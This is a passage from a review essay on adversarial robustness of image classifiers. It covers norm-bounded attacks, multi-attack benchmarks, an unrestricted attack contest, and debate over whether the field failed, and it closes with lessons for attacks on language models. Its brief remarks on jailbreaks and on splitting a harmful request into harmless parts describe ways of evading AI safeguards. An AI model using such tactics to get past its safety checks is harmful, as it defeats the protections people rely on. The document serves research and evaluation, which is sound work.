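Robust networks did worse than ordinary ones on the digits that had changed class. At a radius of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people's new labels 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at that radius never did.

The team also tested a network with certified robustness, meaning a proof guarantees that it gives the original label on 87% of MNIST test digits under any attack within a radius of 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees some answers that people would call wrong.

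A network can learn such answers and still score well on ordinary digits because MNIST contains clues that are too robust. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and remains so after changes of 0.4, but it is presumably a poor sign of an 8 in general.

These figures don't carry over directly to CIFAR-10, where the usual radius is 8/255, or 0.031. The MNIST radii are much larger, and a limit of 0.5 would let an attacker turn every digit into the same grey square. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255, about three times the usual CIFAR-10 radius, reliably fooled people who labelled the pictures. At 8/255 the effect is smaller, and images that people relabel account for only a minority of the record network's failures.

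### Robustness to other changes

A network that resists one kind of change may have little protection against another. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Three limit the L1, L2 or L-infinity norm of the change. The others shift colours, move pixels slightly, distort the picture elastically, alter its JPEG-compressed form (in two ways), or limit LPIPS, a neural-network measure of image similarity.

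The team compared each network h with a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained against only the attack in question. For an attack P, the competitiveness ratio is

$$\mathrm{CR}(h,P) = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

where acc* is the specialist's accuracy. The highest average ratio was 67.76, but the highest worst-case ratio was 3.30. Since no specialist can be more than 100% accurate, every one of the 16 networks must have fallen to 3.3% accuracy or less under at least one attack, when guessing would give 10%.

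The worst case is a severe measure, because one attack at one strength decides it. Lp training does better on the averages. The second-highest average, 65.44, is from a 2021 DeepMind network trained only on L2 attacks, with a million synthetic images. Elastic attacks were among the hardest to resist, and the best network against them had trained only on L-infinity attacks, although its ratio against them was just 38.48. Lp training therefore gives some protection against other changes, but leaves large gaps.

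More data and larger networks, which produced most of the later gains on CIFAR-10, did not close those gaps. In separate experiments on training against LPIPS attacks, a million synthetic images raised the average ratio but left the worst case about the same. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally did better than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, because the networks became weaker against elastic attacks.

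There has been little follow-up. Talluri reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models in 2026, but this is one independent researcher's result and uses a different measure. The same survey describes a 2025 method by Dai and colleagues that keeps training a network as new kinds of attack appear, but offers no guarantee against kinds left out of the training.

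### The case for a toy problem

According to Gilmer and colleagues, Lp attacks were intended in the 2014 paper on linearity as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that its solution would carry over to harder problems. Under a norm limit, an altered picture can keep the original's label without anyone looking at it. If the limit is dropped, people must judge whether each altered picture still fits its label. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that dropping the limit allows more diverse attacks but makes it hard to compare their strength fairly.

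Rando, Zhang and colleagues make the same case with hindsight in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025). The Lp limit let researchers compare methods numerically, and computers could find attacks on image classifiers better than people could. Newer problems, such as attacks on language models, mostly lack these advantages.

Lp robustness is necessary for robustness in the wider sense, so failing an Lp test is more informative than passing one. If a network gives the wrong answer after a change that people can't see, an attacker with more freedom can use the same change. The record network still fails on many pictures that people can recognise after the attack, so we can conclude without a realistic threat model that it isn't robust.

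Passing the test is much weaker evidence. Researchers had come close to solving the Lp problem only on MNIST, and even there the robustness did not carry over to other kinds of changes. When Gilmer and colleagues wrote, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST had withstood every L-infinity attack within 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background pixels, by as much as they liked, which left the digit easy to see, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the digit at a random angle, required no knowledge of the network and fooled it in a median of six tries.

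### Is the attacker too strong?

Carlini's suggestion that the attacker has too much freedom is nearly the opposite of the complaint about realism. Gilmer and colleagues also doubted that real attackers would have full knowledge of the network, and they quoted an earlier warning by Huang and colleagues that assuming too much knowledge can make a threat model "overly pessimistic". A social media site might ban someone after the first attempt to upload a forbidden picture, so a defender could reasonably assume that an attacker has few tries.

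But taking away the attacker's knowledge does not make an ordinary network safe. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures from Twitter that had fooled *Not Hotdog*, a phone app that recognises hot dogs. The people who posted them presumably had no access to the app's network, and some fooled it with an ordinary picture of a granola bar or a traffic cone.

A realistic attacker can often change the picture more freely than the Lp problem allows, but often knows less about the network. The extra freedom can make defense harder, because robust accuracy can't rise when the attacker gains options, while the missing knowledge may make it easier. Whether the realistic problem is harder than the Lp problem depends on which effect is larger.

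### A contest without a norm limit

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest that would let attackers submit any picture. Brown and Olsson (2018) announced it for Google that September in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* and said they wanted to make the task as easy as possible for defenders. A classifier had to tell birds from bicycles and could decline to answer. The organisers would discard any picture that people found ambiguous, such as a bird riding a bicycle.

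Defenders had to publish their code and weights. Their networks also had to classify 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly, so that a network could not win by declining to answer every time. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money. An attacker would win by finding one picture that every human judge called a bird and the network confidently called a bicycle, or the reverse. Because one such mistake was enough to lose, this standard is far stricter than RobustBench's.

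A warm-up with three fixed attacks preceded the contest. One attack rotated and shifted the pictures. The other two, SPSA and the boundary attack, searched for small pixel changes without access to the network's weights. SPSA searched within an L-infinity limit, and the boundary attack looked for small L2 changes. The contest's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists the scores, which allowed a network to decline to answer on a fifth of the pictures.

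| Entry | Date | Rotation and shift | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | September 2018 | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADES | January 2019 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| Adversarial training (Qin and Uesato) | December 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Defenders went from almost nothing to a perfect score in the warm-up in less than 15 months. Both robust entries grew out of Lp research. Zhang and colleagues adapted TRADES to the task by making it resist rotations and shifts as well. But Brown and colleagues had warned that fixed attacks would attract defences that work only against those attacks, so perfect warm-up scores are weak evidence that a network would have survived the real contest.

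That contest seems never to have started. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were checking the winning entry and preparing to launch. Ecosyste.ms lists the last code change as 17 September 2020, and Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing updated in December 2025, gives the same date. Neither page gives a reason why the work stopped.

### Would another problem have moved faster?

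An easier problem would almost certainly have produced higher scores sooner. The warm-up had two classes, let networks decline to answer, and hid the weights from the attacker. Defenders solved it while the CIFAR-10 record was still near 60%, though the scoreboard doesn't show which of these concessions helped most. MNIST was also easier, and by 2020 many researchers considered it nearly solved. Neither of these early successes brought the wider goal much closer.

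Using a smaller radius is the mildest change to the problem. Every network scores at least as well against a weaker attacker, and fewer images could be altered enough to change their true class. But RobustBench's CIFAR-10 tables have used only one radius for each norm, so there is no record of how fast scores would have risen at a smaller one such as 4/255. The rapid gains on ImageNet at that radius don't answer this, because they had other causes too. A smaller radius would also not fully remove the invariance problem. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained at radii below 0.1 made more invariance errors than undefended ones.

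More realistic problems have led to useful work when researchers kept them narrow. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley built to handle the misspellings spammers used to evade detection. It still made errors in the worst case, and no spam filter was perfect a decade or so later. Such work makes systems better against the attacks people use, which may be worth more than a few points on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't bring worst-case robustness any closer.

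The choice of problem therefore better explains why benchmark gains did so little for real security than why those gains slowed. The one broad test with many kinds of attack was harder than the Lp test, and the contest that would have removed the Lp limit never produced a result.

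## Did the field fail, or was the problem hard?

Some critics say researchers chose the wrong problem, while others accept the choice of problem and ask how well researchers did at it. Carlini has asked this most often, in talks in 2019, 2022 and 2024, and his verdict became harsher over time.

### Carlini's three talks

Carlini's *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, the slides of a 2019 keynote, compares research on adversarial examples with research on image generation. Generative adversarial networks produced far better images in 2017 than when they were introduced in 2014. Research on adversarial examples had been going for six years by 2019, and Carlini called its results "less impressive".

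He then listed defences from six conferences between 2016 and 2018 and marked every group as broken, two of them only "mostly" or in part. For four of the groups, he noted what people had learned by breaking them, such as how to choose an attack's loss function and how to recognise obfuscated gradients. He put question marks next to 2019. He argued that the field should measure progress by what it learns instead of by how much robustness it gains. By that measure, he wrote, researchers had learned a lot but "less than I would have hoped".

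The years after 2019 look better judged by what researchers learned than by record robust accuracy. They found that robust test accuracy falls late in training, that generated images can replace photographs as training data, and that some attacked images within the usual perturbation radius no longer show their original class. They also measured how slowly robust accuracy grows with computation.

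In his 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini repeated the comparison with image generators, which by then could draw a corgi riding a bike in Times Square from a written description. He summarised robustness research over the same years with a sad face. He wrote that progress was slow partly because defence is hard, but that this couldn't be the only reason, because cryptographers had also faced a hard problem. They had taken less than six years to arrive at AES, the standard method of encrypting data, which he called "basically perfect". Researchers on adversarial examples were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break.

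Carlini thought the field had achieved something. In his view, researchers had become good at testing defences, at least when they tried hard, and certified robustness on ImageNet had surprised him more than any other result. On one slide he asked who would win, six years of researchers training robust networks or one diffusion model, and he clearly meant the diffusion model. He named three reasons to study adversarial examples: general robustness, resistance to the worst possible attack, and resistance to practical attacks. At the end he wrote "we still have a chance!" next to practical attacks only.

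Nicholas Carlini gave his harshest judgment of the field in a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, where he warned alignment researchers that if they did what his field had done, they would have nothing to show in ten years. Part of his case is that image classifiers are unusually easy to test. Anyone who can train a network by following gradients can attack it the same way, whereas people have to find the bugs in a compiled program one by one. Yet researchers still published defences that didn't work. He said the plateau had many causes but named only one, that the problem may have been too hard.

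He also said that any five-year-old could do the task. That is true of his example, a picture of a cat that an undefended network labels as guacamole. It is less true of the CIFAR-10 test, because adults mislabelled about a third of the attacked pictures that the 2024 record network got wrong.

### Where the nine thousand papers come from

Carlini didn't give a source for his figure of over nine thousand papers, but it probably comes from a list he kept. Carlini (2018), a reading list for newcomers that he last updated in November 2019, mentions an unfiltered list of more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, that list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025. A total of nine thousand in 2024 fits between those two counts.

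A research group at Waseda University has continued the list with a program that learned from the original entries which papers belong on it. By 1 September 2026, the group had added 2,806 papers, for a total of about 16,500. Many cover topics unrelated to small changes to images, including malware, poisoned training data, robots that obey a printed note, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. Of the roughly 145 August 2026 titles that the program rated most likely to belong, only about ten seem to concern adversarial training or the theory of robust classifiers.

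That share was presumably higher before language models became the main subject. Still, the original list covered all research on adversarial examples, including attacks, but Carlini used its total as the number of papers on "this one small problem". The count therefore overstates the work done on the CIFAR-10 test, probably by a lot.

RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table has 98 defended networks, about 1% of nine thousand. The table undercounts the papers that seriously tried to raise robust accuracy within an Lp radius, because many researchers never submit their models and it excludes several kinds of defence. Nobody seems to have counted these papers.

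### Did bad research practice hold the field back?

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, blame the lack of progress largely on researchers rather than on the difficulty of the problem. They argue that researchers focused too narrowly on improving benchmark numbers and took too little care over how they tested defences and defined success. This produced many improvised defences that seemed to work only because they made attacks harder to run. Researchers later broke more than 50 defences from leading conferences, often with standard attacks that already existed when the defences were published, so later work could not build on them.

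The evidence for this pattern is strong, but the timing counts against poor testing as the main cause, since the record began improving more slowly after reliable tests had arrived. Schwinn and colleagues could reply that the wasted years slowed later progress, because people repairing bad defences were not developing good ones. That may be true, but it's hard to test. They also write in their impact statement that technical means alone seem unlikely to solve the robustness problem completely, so even they don't think better habits would have been enough.

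Rando and colleagues put more weight on the difficulty of the problem than on the field's mistakes. The title of their 2025 paper said that such problems were getting harder to solve and to evaluate. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, though in the abstract they warn only that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress". They write that the problem of Lp attacks remains largely unsolved, even though researchers had a clear goal, a simple limit on the attacker and an obvious way to measure success. They also say that careless evaluations often hindered progress, but they don't present them as the main cause of the slowdown.

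The 2026 version includes a section on opposing views. One is that the Lp problem was always a deliberate simplification, and that research on language models looks harder only because people have finally moved on to real security problems. Rando and colleagues agree that a simplified problem can be worth studying. They ask researchers to state whether a paper is about real security or scientific understanding, and they recommend narrow, formal problems for the second purpose. They add that if researchers can't make progress on such problems, there is little hope for vaguer ones.

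For language models, these researchers expect the same troubles, only worse. Carlini noted that nobody can write a formula for "never explain how to build a bomb", and he knew of nobody who could check a language-model defence as quickly as he checks one for images. He advised alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first. Schwinn and colleagues recommend narrow tests with a clear answer, such as whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, on open models that anyone can check. They concede that language models also allow a new kind of defence, in which a separate program screens requests and answers for harmful content. Rando and colleagues object to three other hopes. Forbidding an output everywhere may be easier than labelling every image correctly, but an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless parts. Layers of safeguards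 may be enough, but complicated or secret safeguards are hard to test. Newer models are already harder to attack, but the improvement so far is mostly in typical cases, with little in the worst case.

These verdicts are not fully independent. The paper by Rando and colleagues has four authors, including Carlini and Tramèr, who have both broken many defences. People who spend years doing that see more bad defences than most researchers do. Schwinn and colleagues describe the Rando paper as concurrent work that independently reached similar conclusions, so theirs counts as a separate opinion, but much of their evidence comes from the same re-tests.

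### The case that the field made progress

Some researchers who built the leading defences have criticised the field's record. Mądry, Tsipras and Goodfellow, all early contributors to adversarial training, co-wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). They reported that few defences had survived attacks designed for them and that other researchers had quickly shown most defences to be incorrect. Bartoldson and colleagues call the problem unsolved.

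Adversarial training is the clearest exception to this pattern. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 by less than two percentage points, while many other defences lost most of their claimed robustness. The network that set the 2024 record still relies on their method. Few methods from 2017 still underlie the best result in their branch of machine learning.

The scores also rose from 0% for an undefended CIFAR-10 network to about 74%. On ImageNet, the group that trained a robust billion-weight transformer saw no sign that its gains were levelling off. Their view is more hopeful than Carlini's, although it concerns a test with a smaller radius and far more training data.

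Carlini accepts part of this case. In *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from around the start of 2025, he said that adversarial training usually gives 50%, 60% or perhaps 70% accuracy under attack, which he called good and "much bigger than 0". But he objected that this means little to an attacker, who can try again.

People who call the field a failure can mean that nobody solved the problem, that progress was slow for the effort, or that researchers made avoidable errors, and each claim needs different evidence.

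### Has anyone solved the problem?

Solving the problem would take a network that labels attacked images about as accurately as people do, even when experts design attacks specifically for it. No network has done this yet. The record is 73.71%, while people would score an estimated 90.46% on the same test.

Faults in the benchmark can explain why nobody reaches 100%, but not why the network does worse than people. Removing the invalid images raised both the network's accuracy and people's by about six points, so the gap stayed at about 17 points. Even if the human estimates are too high, the network fails on many pictures that people still recognise.

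Carlini's point about repeated attempts sets a stricter standard. If a network keeps 70% accuracy, he said, an attacker who tries four times will probably succeed once. The attempts have to use different pictures, because robust accuracy already counts the best attack found on each one. If the four pictures are a random sample, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.70^4 \approx 0.76$$

An attacker who can try four randomly chosen pictures has about a 70% chance of fooling the record network at least once. At 90% robust accuracy, the ceiling that the scaling formula predicts, the chance would be 34%. Keeping it below 1% would take a robust accuracy of about 99.75%. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers get only 99.50% of unaltered pictures right, so they would fail this test without any attacker. The risk from repeated attempts is a good reason not to rely on a classifier for security,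 but resisting them is too high a standard for judging whether research on classifiers has succeeded.

### Was progress slow for the effort?

Judging whether the field failed requires a measure of effort and a fair comparison. The usual measure of effort is the number of papers. When Carlini's list had little more than 1,000 entries in 2019, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59.53%. By the time the list had passed 9,000, the record had risen by only 14 points. That is little progress per paper, but it is weak evidence of failure if most of the papers were not about raising the score.

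RobustBench entries are a better measure, and they give a more mixed picture. The 65 entries from 2020 to 2022 raised the record from 59.53% to 66.56%, a gain of 7.0 points, and the 14 entries from 2023 and 2024 raised it by another 7.2 points. So the later researchers gained about as much with less than a quarter as many networks, though some of them used much more computation. Even their effort was small by industry standards. Training the 2024 record network took roughly 1/14,000 of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.

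That also weakens the comparison with image generators, which attracted far more money and computation after 2019. The goals are different too, since people judge a generator by its typical pictures and can overlook a bad one, while a robust classifier has to give the right answer for every allowed change to a picture. Slow progress is less surprising on a worst-case goal like this than on an average-case one.

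The comparison with cryptography is better, because a cipher also has to withstand a determined attacker. But Carlini said in the interview that people had spent about 30 years breaking ciphers and learning how to make them robust, a longer history than the one on his slides. AES has no general proof of security. Its designers could show that particular known attacks would fail, and experts have since tried for about 25 years to find an attack that works. Carlini thought the same cycle of attack and repair might one day produce robust machine learning, but that this would probably be harder, because a cipher only has to be secure while a classifier first has to be useful.

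Cryptographers also react to much smaller weaknesses. Breaking AES with a 128-bit key should take about 2^128 steps. If someone found a method that took half as many, Carlini said, people would start to worry and look for a replacement, even though the attack would still take longer than the age of the universe. No robust image classifier has come near that margin. Attackers can find errors in the best ones on a single computer, so defenders have never had a sound design that needed only small repairs.

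Carlini also described an experiment that suggests why repairs are so difficult. Tramèr, Papernot and others found the direction in which a small change to an image harmed a classifier most, then forbade the attacker to use it. The attacker found another direction at right angles to the first, and they forbade that one too. As Carlini recalls, the attacker could keep finding new directions dozens of times, each a little less effective than the one before. A defence that blocks the attacks its designers know about can therefore leave many others open. This may be one reason adversarial training, which makes a new attack at every step, has done better than defences that remove one weakness.

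This evidence doesn't show how fast the field should have moved. Progress per paper was slow, and the field advanced more slowly than image generation, but neither comparison is fair. Progress was fairly steady until 2024 among the groups that used the most data and computation.

### Could researchers have avoided the errors?

Researchers are not always to blame for using a test that turns out to be wrong, because sometimes nobody knew a better one. In his 2019 keynote, Carlini separated defences broken by existing attacks from those broken by new ones. This distinction helps in judging blame, because the designers could have found the first kind of failure themselves.

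Many failures were of that kind. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences without any new technique. Carlini said in the interview that he breaks image defences by going through a long list of things he has broken before and looking for the pattern that fits, which he doesn't consider new science. A defence published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, probably the one from his 2024 talk, took him an hour or two to break.

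Some earlier failures are easier to excuse, because Athalye and colleagues had to develop new techniques to break several of the 2018 defences, and the designers could hardly have run those attacks. After their paper, anyone could look for the warning signs it listed. In his keynote, Carlini used the phrase "Cargo Cult Evaluations" for tests that copy the form of a proper security evaluation without its substance. By then most researchers knew they should attack their own defences, but too many ran a weak attack and stopped when it failed.

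The field also relied on very few people to check its work. Carlini said that his own papers had probably broken more image-classifier defences than all other papers combined, mostly, he said, because he enjoys it. Conference reviewers rarely have time to write an attack, and researchers get less credit for breaking someone else's defence than for proposing a new one. AutoAttack and RobustBench let anyone run a reasonable test in a few hours, but they came seven years after the discovery of adversarial examples.

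Careful researchers also missed things they could have found earlier. Until Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting in 2020, many people compared new methods with a baseline that early stopping would have improved.

Avoidable error was therefore common and wasted much work. It had less effect on the record for robust accuracy, which came from adversarially trained networks that survived later attacks. People who break defences have also made errors. Carlini, who wrote in 2019 that mistakes are okay in testing a defence but not in testing an attack, co-authored the flawed attack on multi-resolution ensembles in 2024.
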